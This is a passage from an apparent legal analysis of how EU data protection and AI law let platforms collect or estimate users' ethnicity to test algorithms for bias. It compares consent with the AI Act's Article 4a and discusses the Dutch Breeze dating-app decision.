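A different procedure could remove the pressure to consent. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest asking rejected applicants for consent after the employer has filled the job, when refusing can no longer harm their chances. Organisations could also make the question optional, have an independent body collect and hold the answers, and guarantee that refusing has no effect on any service.

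Each of these measures deals with a different source of pressure:

- An optional question removes the condition that Article 7(4) is concerned with.
- Asking after the decision means that a refusal can't influence it.
- An independent body can prevent the employer from finding out who answered and who refused.
- A guarantee that the service stays the same protects people against detriment, if the organisation keeps its word.

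The EDPB's roadworks and office film examples suggest that such measures matter a lot, because even a public authority or an employer can obtain free consent if nothing the person needs depends on it. But neither the guidelines nor the Meta judgment deals with a voluntary ethnicity question for a bias test. An organisation that asks one applies general rules to a new situation and bears the risk of getting them wrong.

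Asking for consent after the hiring decision only partly removes the pressure to agree. To find out whether its system discriminates, an employer has to know the ethnicity of both the people it hired and the people it rejected. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 jobs, and all 950 rejected applicants agree to state their ethnicity. Of these, 300 belong to ethnic minorities. If none of the 50 new employees does, the success rate for minority applicants was 0%. If all of them do, it was 50 out of 350, or 14%. The employer can't narrow this range without data on its new employees, and it has even more power over them than it had over the applicants. Some rejected applicants may also be reluctant to refuse because they hope to apply again.

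An independent body helps more with this, because it can ask everyone the question and report only totals to the employer. But it has to receive each applicant's outcome from the employer, match it with their answer and keep the matched data secure, and applicants have to trust an organisation they may never have heard of. In their slides for a 2023 event at the French data protection authority, *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) describe the use of a third party as "complex" and note that no perfect safeguards exist.

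Two objections remain even if consent is freely given. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that an organisation may feel uncomfortable asking people about their ethnicity, and that the sample won't be representative if too many refuse. Making it easier to refuse strengthens a platform's legal position but is likely to reduce the number of answers it gets.

### Recruitment platforms

A job site does not employ its users, so the EDPB's remarks about employers do not apply to it directly. But the guidelines state that imbalances of power can also occur in other situations, and a job site decides which candidates employers see first. Employers are often the site's paying customers, so candidates may well suspect that it will pass their ethnicity data on to employers, or treat a refusal to answer as a sign of an uncooperative worker.

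A job site can't easily ask after the decision, because it ranks the same candidate again for every search rather than making a single decision. Waiting until users report that they have found a job would yield data only on people who had succeeded. It may be better to ask at a time unconnected to any application, for example by email a few weeks after the user last applied for a job. Asking in the middle of an application form is the worst option, since most of the other questions there do affect the user's chances.

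Whether consent is freely given also depends on who wants the test. If an employer hires a recruitment platform to run its selection procedure and asks it to collect ethnicity data, applicants are effectively answering the employer, so the platform faces the problem in van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius's example. A job site that tests its own ranking has a better case that consent is free, particularly if an outside body holds the answers and employers never see them. Even then, the case is arguable at best for users who are unemployed and depend heavily on the site.

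### Labour platforms

Delivery and taxi apps have far more power over the people who work through them. Their algorithms may assign work, set pay and suspend accounts. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

Recital 39 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) states that platform workers often have no genuine choice, or cannot refuse without harming their contractual relationship, so their consent "cannot be assumed to be freely given". It concludes that digital labour platforms should not process workers' personal data on the basis of consent, and it makes no exception for bias tests.

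A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a binding rule. Article 7, which lists the processing that platforms must not carry out with automated systems, does not mention consent. A labour platform could therefore argue that it may still rely on consent in exceptional cases. This argument would be very weak, because the platform would have to explain why its workers could consent freely when the EU legislature had said in general terms that they could not.

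Article 7 prohibits platforms from processing any personal data with automated monitoring or decision-making systems to "infer" racial or ethnic origin. The ban also applies to other automated systems that take or support decisions affecting workers. It covers self-employed people as well as employees, and applies from the start of recruitment.

Article 7 does not seem to prohibit asking workers their ethnicity directly, because recording their answers involves no inference. It does prohibit a platform from building an estimate of ethnicity into the system that distributes work. It is less clear whether a separate auditing program could estimate workers' ethnicity from their surnames. Such a program makes no decisions about workers, but its results may lead the platform to change a system that does. In any case, the platform would need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

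The directive also requires labour platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions, including on equal treatment at work where applicable. They must do this at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation identifies a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing or discontinuing the system. So the legislature wants labour platforms to look for discrimination, but not to obtain the data through consent. They need another legal basis, and Article 4a of the AI Act is the most obvious candidate.

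A trade union or university could collect the data instead. Under the right to data portability in Article 9(6) of the directive, workers can have the platform send the data generated by their work directly to a third party, free of charge. A research group could ask couriers for these records and, with their explicit consent, for their ethnicity. The platform would know who had requested a transfer but would not see the answers about ethnicity. Recital 39 concerns processing by the platforms themselves, and a university has no control over whether couriers get work. A union might have to be more careful about pressure among colleagues.

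Member States had to transpose the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four did so in time, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having transposed it, and reported that about half of the remaining countries were still debating legislation. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so workers in most of the EU cannot yet rely on Article 7 against a platform. This delay matters less for consent because the GDPR's rule on imbalance already applies across the EU, and a data protection authority could use it to reach the same conclusion as recital 39.

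### Dominant social networks

Under the Meta judgment, users of a dominant social network can consent freely even if, like many, they feel that they cannot leave, but they must be able to refuse the particular request and stay. An optional question about ethnicity, which users can ignore while everything else works as before, could meet that standard even if the network has no serious competitors.

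The network would need strong evidence, though, because its dominance already counts against it. Its history of making money from personal data may also count against it. Users who know this history may doubt that the company wants their ethnicity only for a test, and some may agree because they assume it already knows. An external auditor and a short, fixed retention period would make the promise to use the data only for the test more credible.

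The largest platforms must also comply with Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital "gatekeepers", which restricts how they combine personal data from different services without users' consent. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2024) interprets Article 5(2) alongside the Meta judgment, and notes that the European Commission's investigation into Meta shows how seriously the Commission takes the duty to offer users an alternative. A network that wanted to combine users' answers about their ethnicity with data from its messaging or shopping services could therefore face questions from more than one regulator.

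### Small dating apps

A small dating app comes closest to the situation in which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept consent as freely given, because it has no market power and controls nobody's income. Breeze, whose matching algorithm the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered, is one such app.

A small app must still meet the other requirements. It cannot make the ethnicity question compulsory on the grounds that users can easily switch to another app, because the EDPB does not count competitors' services as an alternative. Users can also feel some pressure to answer. They want matches, and if the app asks for their ethnicity along with their height and hobbies, they may reasonably think that leaving the question blank will make them less visible. Someone who has just paid for a year's subscription has more to lose by annoying the company than someone with a free account.

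These problems have fairly simple solutions. The app's operator can put the question on a separate screen, well after registration, and explain that neither the matching algorithm nor other members will have access to the answer. The operator should also be able to show that users who refused still get as many suggestions as before. If it does all this, users' consent is very probably free, and the harder question will be whether enough of them agree.

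### Payment for answers

A platform that expects few volunteers may want to pay them. The EDPB says that the GDPR "does not preclude all incentives", but that the controller must prove consent was still freely given. The EDPB sets no maximum payment.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives examples that distinguish losing a benefit from suffering a disadvantage. In one, a fashion retailer offers general discounts to subscribers and tailored discounts to those who agree to share their shopping preferences. Customers who withdraw consent go back to the general discounts, which the EDPB does not consider a detriment. But if a bank raises its fees for customers who refuse to let other companies use their payment details for marketing, consent is not freely given.

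A platform can turn a reward for consenting into a penalty for refusing by raising its prices. Suppose a dating app costs €10 a month and gives a €2 discount to users who state their ethnicity. Those who refuse still pay €10. If the app first raises its price to €12 and then offers the discount, those who consent pay the old price and those who refuse pay €2 more, so the "reward" is really a charge for privacy. A one-off voucher unrelated to the subscription price avoids this problem.

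Rewarding users with visibility is much worse. If a job site moves candidates up its search results when they answer a question about their ethnicity, it moves others down, so rewarding some users penalises the rest. This would also distort the ranking the site was trying to test.

The amount offered also affects whether consent is freely given. Most people can ignore €5, but €200 could be very hard to refuse for someone who is behind on the rent. If minority users have lower incomes on average, this pressure falls mainly on the people whose data are most sensitive. The EDPB also warns that personal data must not become, "directly or indirectly", what a user gives in return under a contract, so an offer that looks like buying someone's ethnicity data is risky at any amount.

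The safest method is to pay everyone who responds to the request, including those who choose No. This costs more per ethnicity disclosed, but payment no longer depends on consent, and people have no need to invent an ethnicity to get paid. Users who later withdraw consent should be able to keep the payment, because having to return it would make withdrawal costly.

### Repeated prompts and manipulative design

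The EDPB's guidelines on consent do not limit how often a platform may ask for it, but their general rule about inappropriate pressure still applies. If a platform asks at every login, some users will eventually agree only to stop the requests. The platform would struggle to prove that a user who chose No ten times and then chose Yes had consented freely.

Under Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, if a user refuses to let a gatekeeper combine their data, the gatekeeper may not repeat the request for the same purpose more than once within a year. This rule does not cover ordinary bias tests or apply to smaller platforms, but it is a useful comparison. As a rough standard, sending one reminder to users who ignored the first request and none to those who refused seems defensible. The platform has to keep a record of refusals to respect them, so it should store that record separately from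 the data its algorithms use.

Design can pressure users in less obvious ways. A screen might have a large coloured Yes button and a small grey link for No, or hide the No option in a menu called "More options". It might display the warning "incomplete profiles get fewer views", which implies a penalty even if none exists. If the warning is false, it is also deception, which the EDPB lists as a form of detriment.

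Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through the design of their interfaces. However, it does not apply to practices the GDPR already covers, so a misleading consent screen is mainly a matter for data protection authorities.

Because bias tests serve a good cause, a platform might be tempted to make users feel guilty for refusing consent, for example by labelling its buttons "Yes, I want to help end discrimination" and "No, I don't care". People from minorities may have excellent reasons to protect such sensitive information. The platform may explain why it needs the data, and even say that the test will be less reliable if few people take part, but the button labels should not imply anything about the character of people who refuse.

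A platform can test its consent screen before showing it to all users. It can show the planned version to one random group and a plain version, with "agree" and "refuse" buttons that look the same, to another. If many fewer people agree on the plain version, the planned design was probably influencing their decision.

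## The AI Act's route without consent

Since 27 July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has let organisations process special-category data to detect and correct bias in AI systems without asking the people concerned for consent. This gives a platform another way to use ethnicity data if it cannot obtain valid consent or expects too few users to give it. Organisations may process the data only where strictly necessary, and they must meet six conditions.

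### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The AI Act of 2024 already contained a narrower permission. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against any they find. Article 10(5) allowed these providers to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct such biases.

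Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, welcomed Article 10(5) as one of the world's first attempts to balance data protection against non-discrimination in this area, but found its usefulness limited. An employer that rents a recruitment system from a software company is a deployer, so it could not rely on the provision, even though it knows far more than the software company about who applies for its jobs. The provision also covered only biases in the data used to develop a system, but biased results can also come from the design of the algorithm or the mix of people who use it. It did not cover dating apps because they are not high-risk.

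The European Commission's 2021 proposal also covered bias "monitoring". The legislature left that word out, and van Bekkum thinks it did so to stop providers from processing sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), providers whose systems were not clearly high-risk could either give up testing for bias with sensitive data or argue that their systems were high-risk, which would have brought many other obligations.

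On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) deletes Article 10(5) and inserts Article 4a. Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the legislature deleted it six days earlier, before any provider could rely on it.

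### Paragraph 1: providers of high-risk systems

Article 4a(1) gives providers of high-risk systems much the same permission as before. A job site that develops its own system for ranking candidates is probably such a provider, because the AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk.

The processing must be "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum interprets this phrase using the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which requires a measure to have a precise purpose and to be the least intrusive of those that would work. A provider therefore has to decide which bias it is looking for and how to measure it before it collects anything. If a random sample of 20,000 candidates would give a precise enough answer, a job site can't justify collecting the ethnicity of all one million.

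The provider must also meet all of these conditions:

- (a) It cannot effectively detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- (b) It limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- (c) It strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people who are bound by confidentiality can see the data.
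- (d) It does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them access the data in any other way.
- (e) It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its GDPR records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Condition (a) may be harder for public bodies to meet than for private platforms. In the audit of the Dutch student grants agency, aggregated figures from the national statistics office were enough to reveal the unequal treatment, so an organisation that can obtain such figures may not need individual students' data. A dating app probably can't ask a statistics office to match its users against population records. Published postcode averages are a poor substitute because, as van Bekkum notes of a similar case, they describe the general population rather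 than the people the system assesses.

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns in real ones. Van Bekkum points out that creating them still requires a representative sample of real sensitive data. Article 4a could permit a provider to collect that sample, and the provider could then delete it and keep only the synthetic version.

Condition (e) suits a single test better than a series. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the assumption that an organisation briefly introduces sensitive data, measures the bias and then removes it. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, need repeated checks, as does a search ranking that a job site retrains every month. The site could reasonably keep the answers until a follow-up test confirms that its correction worked, but keeping them indefinitely for routine monitoring would be hard to reconcile with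 strict necessity or condition (e).

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into a checklist for providers of recruitment tools. The questions include whether system logs record every access, whether the provider has a written deletion procedure, and whether its records state the exact purpose, such as comparing a model's accuracy across ethnic groups. A small company could answer them at little expense, but it would have to do so before the test.

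### Paragraph 2: other systems, and deployers

Paragraph 2 extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. It therefore covers dating apps, rental sites, marketplaces, and employers that use third-party recruitment software.

These organisations must meet the same six conditions and standard of strict necessity. The bias they are looking for must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Paragraph 2 particularly mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. This can easily happen in a dating app. If the app rarely shows members of a minority, they receive few likes, and the app may then show them even less because of it.

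Paragraph 2 doesn't mention training, validation or testing data, so it seems to also cover biases that arise from an algorithm's design or its users. This could help even a job site that paragraph 1 already covers. A site that both develops and uses its ranking system is a provider and a deployer. It could examine its development data as a provider under paragraph 1, and actual search results as a deployer under paragraph 2.

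The paragraph expressly creates no obligation to test for bias. A dating app that never checks its algorithm does not breach Article 4a, although it could still lose a discrimination case.

Article 4a does not cover every algorithm or every organisation that might want to test one. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs. According to van Bekkum, traditional rule-based software seems to fall outside this definition in principle, though the context matters. The Dutch student grants agency's risk score used a few fixed rules and no machine learning, so Article 4a might not have covered a test of it. It may not cover a test of a platform's simple hand-written ranking formula either.

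A university, trade union or newspaper that investigates somebody else's platform is normally neither the provider nor the deployer of the platform's system, so it needs consent or another exception to collect ethnicity data.

### From when each paragraph applies

Neither paragraph of Article 4a has its own starting date. The article's number places it in Chapter I of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025 under Article 113, so both paragraphs have applied since the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. However, according to Recital 9 of that regulation, the legal basis should apply from the AI Act's "entry into application", which could mean 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The six-day difference does not affect tests that start now.

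The European Parliament and the Council have postponed the duty in Article 10 to look for bias. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to recruitment tools and the other uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by EU product safety laws. Until then, according to Recital 9, providers may use Article 4a to prepare. A job site may therefore test its ranking now, more than a year before it has to examine its data for bias.

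### Recital 9 and the link to the GDPR

Article 4a relies on Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, the exception for substantial public interest. A law that uses this exception must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain suitable and specific safeguards.

Recital 9 states that bias detection and correction are a substantial public interest because they protect people from the adverse effects of bias, including discrimination. It adds that deployers can also cause such bias, and that it can arise in systems that are not high-risk. The legislature considered that it had met the requirements of Article 9(2)(g) by applying the old safeguards of Article 10(5) to the wider permission. But a recital cannot settle whether those requirements are met, and the Court of Justice could still examine whether Article 4a is proportionate.

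The regulation applies in every member state without national legislation. This makes Article 4a a much safer basis than consent in Spain, where consent alone may not lift the ban. Its effect in France is harder to predict, because the Constitutional Council objects to the use of ethnic categories themselves.

The rest of the GDPR still applies, so a platform also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Van Bekkum thinks a legal obligation is the most plausible basis for providers of high-risk systems, since Article 10 of the AI Act requires them to look for bias. But that duty does not yet apply, and Article 4a(2) creates no duty. For now, a private platform's best option is probably legitimate interests, which lets an organisation process data for its own or others' justified purposes unless people's rights outweigh them. A dating app would have to rely on legitimate interests permanently.

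### What the data protection authorities asked for

On 20 January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data processing by the EU's own institutions, assessed the Commission's proposal in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) and supported a wider permission in principle. They reasoned that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that a biased system may harm many more people than those whose data an organisation uses to test it.

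They objected to several details, above all the weaker necessity test. The Commission wanted to replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else.

| Request by the EDPB and EDPS | Final text |
|---|---|
| Require strict necessity in all cases | Met in both paragraphs. |
| Outside high-risk systems, allow processing only in clearly defined cases where the possible harm is serious enough | Partly met. Processing must be exceptional and concern certain kinds of harm, but there is no separate test of how serious the harm is. |
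| Limit paragraph 2 to the kinds of bias listed in Article 10 | Met. |
| Give specific examples of systems that are not high-risk but justify such processing | Barely met. Recital 9 has one example, tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. |
| Clarify whether all providers and deployers have a duty to test, since "may" is ambiguous | Largely met. The word "may" remains, but paragraph 2 now rules out a duty. |

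The restored strict necessity test makes the biggest practical difference, since a platform cannot use Article 4a merely because ethnicity data would be useful. The single example in recital 9 offers little help to a dating app or a marketplace, which must judge for itself whether the bias it suspects is serious enough.

The EDPB and EDPS also stressed that data protection authorities would be the main supervisors of this processing. Article 4a does not mention them, but Article 2(7) of the AI Act confirms that EU data protection law applies, so a user who suspects misuse can complain to the national authority.

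### Whether the exception was a good idea

Before the AI Act became law, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023) collected the arguments for and against such an exception. The two researchers later wrote that they had repeatedly changed their minds while working on the paper, and concluded that politicians should decide how to balance the arguments.

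The best argument for an exception is that it makes discrimination easier to find. Companies can check their own systems, equality bodies can supervise companies more easily if those companies hold the data, and researchers can run independent tests if companies share it. People might also trust an organisation more if they know it tests for discrimination, though van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not find this argument very persuasive.

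Both the Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights have held that merely storing personal data can interfere with fundamental rights. Many people feel uneasy about a company holding a record of their ethnicity, even if no human ever looks at it. Hackers may steal the data, and a later owner or government may find new uses for it. During the occupation of the Netherlands, the Nazis used population records that included religion and ethnicity to find Jewish people. Companies could also use bias testing as a pretext for collecting large amounts of sensitive data, which would subject the groups the tests are supposed to protect to surveillance.

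There was also a practical objection that an organisation has no good reason to collect the data if it can't run a meaningful test. In interview studies from 2019 and 2021, people who worked on AI systems said they often lacked accurate data and did not always know which groups to examine.

Article 4a's rules on security, access and deletion reduce the risks of theft and reuse, and a company that has to explain in writing why it needs the data will find it harder to use testing as a pretext. These safeguards do not address the objection of people who do not want a company to record their ethnicity at all. Condition (d) also reduces the benefit of testing, because a platform that relies on Article 4a cannot pass the data to independent researchers, and a company that tests its own algorithm can usually decide whether anyone else learns the result.

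Consent gives each person control over their data, but if many people refuse, discrimination against their group may go undetected. Article 4a puts the group's interest first. That seems defensible for a recruitment system, which affects people's livelihoods, but less clearly so for a shop's product recommendations.

### How the two routes compare for a job site

Example Jobs BV, the fictional job site with the consent screen, develops and uses its own AI system for ranking candidates. It could choose either route.

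| | Explicit consent | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Any controller, including a university that works with the site | Only the system's providers and deployers |
| What the site must show | Each user received clear information and agreed expressly and freely | Processing is strictly necessary, other data would not be enough, and the site meets the remaining conditions |
| Outside auditor | May receive the data if the consent covers this | May not receive or access the data, at least if the auditor is independent |
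| Deletion | When the test ends or the user withdraws consent | When the site has corrected the bias or the retention period ends |
| User who does not want to take part | Can choose No, or withdraw later | Can leave the question blank, and may be able to object |

When a job site relies on consent, the hardest thing to show is that candidates felt free to refuse. Under Article 4a, the site does not have to show this to overcome the ban in Article 9, but it has to justify its method in detail.

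It is uncertain how far condition (d) restricts the use of outside help. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes processors, but the AI Act refers to "other parties", which could include them. That reading would cause trouble for any platform that stores its data with a cloud company, so the legislature probably did not intend it. However, an independent auditor that decides for itself how to analyse the data clearly seems to be another party.

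This is unfortunate, because an audit is more credible if the auditor is independent. The auditor could still design the test, let the site's staff run it and receive only the aggregated results, but would then have to trust the staff. Multi-party computation could allow a joint calculation without either side seeing the other's data. Van Bekkum also thinks condition (d), which restricts what leaves the provider, does not stop a provider from receiving anonymised data from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office.

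Where a site relies on consent, users who object need only refuse it. Under Article 4a, the site does not need their permission, but the article does not oblige them to answer its questions. If the site holds data on their ethnicity anyway, their right to object depends on its legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Where that basis is legitimate interests, Article 21 lets users object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the site must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Users have no such right where the basis is a legal obligation. Candidates may therefore lose the right to object to some tests of recruitment tools in December 2027, when the duty to examine those tools for bias begins to apply.

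In any case, the site has to tell users what it is doing. Van Bekkum warns that if too many of them object, the remaining data may no longer be representative, which is the same problem that refusals cause when a site relies on consent.

### Whether Article 4a covers new data

Article 4a permits organisations to "process" special-category data and does not mention collecting them. But the GDPR's definition of processing includes collection, and van Bekkum read the same word in Article 10(5) as allowing providers to collect sensitive data. If Article 4a did not cover collection, it would be almost useless, because the ban has kept most platforms from holding ethnicity data.

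Estimating ethnicity is also processing, so Article 4a could in principle permit a platform to estimate it from surnames. The platform would have to show that this was the least intrusive method that worked. It could argue that an estimate spares users an awkward question, but users may well find it more intrusive for a company to guess their ethnicity than to ask. Errors in these estimates further weaken the argument.

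Other bans remain in place. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits most systems that infer individuals' race from biometric data, so a dating app probably could not analyse faces in profile photos for this purpose. The Platform Work Directive's ban on inferring workers' ethnicity still applies to delivery and taxi apps.

### Whether consent remains available

A platform may still choose consent, because the exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR are alternatives and nothing in Article 4a makes that article the only basis for bias tests. The platform needs consent for purposes that Article 4a does not cover, such as publishing diversity figures or giving users' answers to a university.

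The option of asking for consent could, however, make Article 4a harder to use. If a test with volunteers would give a reliable answer, a regulator might consider it less intrusive and conclude that processing without consent was not strictly necessary. A platform would have a good reply if it could show that it had run a pilot and too few volunteers took part. Condition (a) does not itself require such a pilot, because it refers only to other data, not to other legal bases.

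It is also unclear whether a provider that has consent must still meet conditions (a) to (f). Article 4a imposes them on "such processing", which seems to mean processing that relies on the permission in that article. But the amended Article 10(1) also requires the data sets behind a high-risk system to meet the criteria in Article 4a(1). A strict regulator could apply those criteria to ethnicity data in the sets even if every user had consented. A job site can reduce this risk by following the rules on security, access and deletion anyway, but following condition (d) would prevent it from giving the data to an outside auditor.

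A platform may not ask for consent and then fall back on Article 4a when people withdraw it, so its request has to match the route it has chosen. A platform that uses Article 4a should explain why it is asking for ethnicity data and that answering is voluntary, and it should avoid the words "I consent".

### When users do not answer

Article 4a removes a legal obstacle, but it doesn't give a platform information that users decline to provide. If a platform asks 10,000 users for their ethnicity and 3,000 reply, it still has only 3,000 answers.

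Under the AI Act's route, an employer could use answers from job applicants, whose consent would generally be invalid, and people could not remove their data partway through a test by withdrawing consent. Some users may also be more willing to answer a short question with a clear explanation than to complete a formal declaration of consent, though this is a guess.

Article 4a doesn't expressly prohibit a platform from making a question about ethnicity compulsory, but it requires appropriate safeguards for people's fundamental rights, and the GDPR's principle of fairness still applies. A compulsory question without a "prefer not to say" option would be hard to defend under either requirement and would encourage false answers.

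The platform could also estimate the ethnicity of the 7,000 users who did not reply. Unlike consent, Article 4a might make this lawful if the platform could show strict necessity and had told users about the estimation in advance. Still, estimating the ethnicity of someone who has just declined to state it is hard to call fair, and that person would have good grounds to object.

### Other exceptions and UK law

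Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that none of the other seemingly relevant exceptions in Article 9(2) helped organisations that wanted to test AI systems.

The exception for employment and social security law, in point (b), requires a specific EU or national law or a collective agreement. The Netherlands, for example, has used it to let employers process health data to help staff return to work after an illness, a purpose unrelated to bias. Point (j), on scientific research and statistics, also depends on legislation.

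Point (f) allows processing necessary for legal claims. The exception does not cover preparations for a merely possible dispute, so a platform cannot rely on it to test its algorithm just to avoid being sued. A platform could use it once a user has brought a discrimination claim, but only for data necessary to that case.

The United Kingdom took a different approach while a member state. Schedule 1 to its Data Protection Act 2018 uses the substantial public interest exception to permit equality monitoring. Organisations may process data on ethnic origin and some other characteristics where necessary to check or monitor whether different groups receive equal opportunities or treatment. They may not rely on this provision to make decisions about particular individuals, or where the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress.

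This is simpler than Article 4a. It covers any organisation and any kind of decision, with or without AI, and the words "keep under review" suit regular monitoring. People can stop the processing of their own data by giving the organisation written notice and a reasonable time to comply, without explaining their particular situation. But it has fewer detailed rules on access and deletion. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius list six other countries and territories with exceptions for non-discrimination purposes, including South Africa, Ghana and Jersey.

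### Changes and guidance still to come

The Commission proposed separate amendments to the GDPR on the same day as Article 4a, but they are not yet law. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed on their negotiating position. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

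The EDPB and EDPS also mentioned in their joint opinion that the EDPB and the Commission were preparing guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, and planned to issue them in 2026. These guidelines do not appear to have come out by early December. They would be an obvious place to explain who counts as an "other party" under condition (d), and whether a platform must try consent before relying on Article 4a.

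## The dating app Breeze and other real audits for ethnic bias

Graduates of Delft University of Technology founded the Dutch dating app Breeze in 2020. In 2023, the company told the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that its matching algorithm might be disadvantaging users with dark skin, and the Institute agreed. As de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025), this was one of the first European decisions to apply non-discrimination law to an algorithm.

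Breeze had roughly 30,000 active users a month and had not asked any of them for their ethnicity. It suspected discrimination but had no data to test the suspicion.

### How Breeze came to suspect its algorithm

Breeze shows each user only a few profiles a day. If two users like each other, the app prompts them to arrange a date and charges them for the match. On apps with an almost endless supply of profiles, users can keep rejecting suggestions until they find someone they like. Breeze users can't do this, so the algorithm has much more influence over whom they meet.

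The suspicion arose partly from a survey about improving the app, in which some users said they were not seeing enough ethnic diversity in their suggestions. Breeze then examined the app and concluded that it was probably less likely to show dark-skinned users than light-skinned ones. Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI* quotes a post by Thomas Crul, a matchmaking researcher at the company, who suspected that the algorithm "reinforces human prejudices".

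For each pair of users, the algorithm estimated a match percentage, which de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe in an earlier draft of their paper as the combined likelihood that the two will like each other. The algorithm learned from profile texts and past likes, and had no access to photos. Breeze told the Institute that it did not know exactly how the algorithm calculated the percentage.

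The company's reasoning went as follows:

1. Most Breeze users have light skin.
2. People looking for a date often prefer someone of their own ethnicity.
3. Dark-skinned users therefore have a lower match percentage on average.
4. The algorithm favours profiles with a high match percentage, so it shows dark-skinned users less often.

A small difference in preferences can cause a large difference in visibility. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking one profile and a 25% chance of liking another, and the owner of each profile has a 30% chance of liking the user back. If these chances are independent, the match percentages are 9% and 7.5%. But if the app shows only five profiles that day and five others score above 7.5%, the second profile does not appear.

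Researchers call this popularity bias, meaning that an algorithm recommends popular items more often than their popularity justifies. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius also use Breeze as their example of a feedback loop, because users cannot like profiles they are not shown.

### Two questions and decision 2023-82

Breeze asked the Institute whether non-discrimination law allowed it to adapt the algorithm to promote diversity. It also asked how far it could go beyond compensating for discrimination, using measures that increased dark-skinned users' chances of a match but might look like favouritism.

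The Institute answered on 6 September 2023 in decision 2023-82. It first had to decide whether the Dutch Equal Treatment Act applied, since anyone can create a Breeze profile and the app is initially free. It held that Breeze provides an economic service by actively mediating between users, and that people can have less access to a service if it works sufficiently worse for them.

The Institute accepted that users are free to choose dates by ethnicity, but said Breeze may not amplify their preferences. It found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data indicating ethnicity and Breeze kept users' photos separate from the algorithm. It did find indirect discrimination, because the apparently neutral algorithm showed the profiles of dark-skinned users less often.

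Breeze had offered no justification for this effect, so the Institute concluded that the company was not only allowed but required to remove it or prevent it in future.

### Why equal visibility is not positive discrimination

Breeze's second question was about positive discrimination. The Equal Treatment Act permits measures that give women or people from an ethnic or cultural minority a privileged position only if they aim to reduce existing inequalities and are reasonably proportionate to that aim.

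The Institute has applied this condition strictly. In 2019, Eindhoven University of Technology temporarily reserved all its academic vacancies for women, and the Institute rejected the programme. It approved a later version that covered only disciplines where women made up less than 35% of staff.

Breeze did not need to meet this condition. In the Institute's view, preventing indirect discrimination would not give dark-skinned users a privileged position, because the app would show them only as often as other users. This view is sensible because otherwise a company that repaired a biased algorithm would have a harder legal case to make than one that left it alone.

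A court might not agree with the Institute. *The Neutrality Fallacy*, a 2024 paper by Weerts and colleagues that de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss, supports the Institute's approach but says that courts would probably treat such changes to algorithms as quotas under current case law. The Court of Justice of the European Union has allowed recruitment quotas only if they are proportionate, serve as tiebreakers between candidates, and leave room for exceptions in individual cases.

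The Institute's answer covers measures that make dark-skinned users as visible as others, but without ethnicity data Breeze cannot tell when they are equally visible.

### A finding based on assumptions

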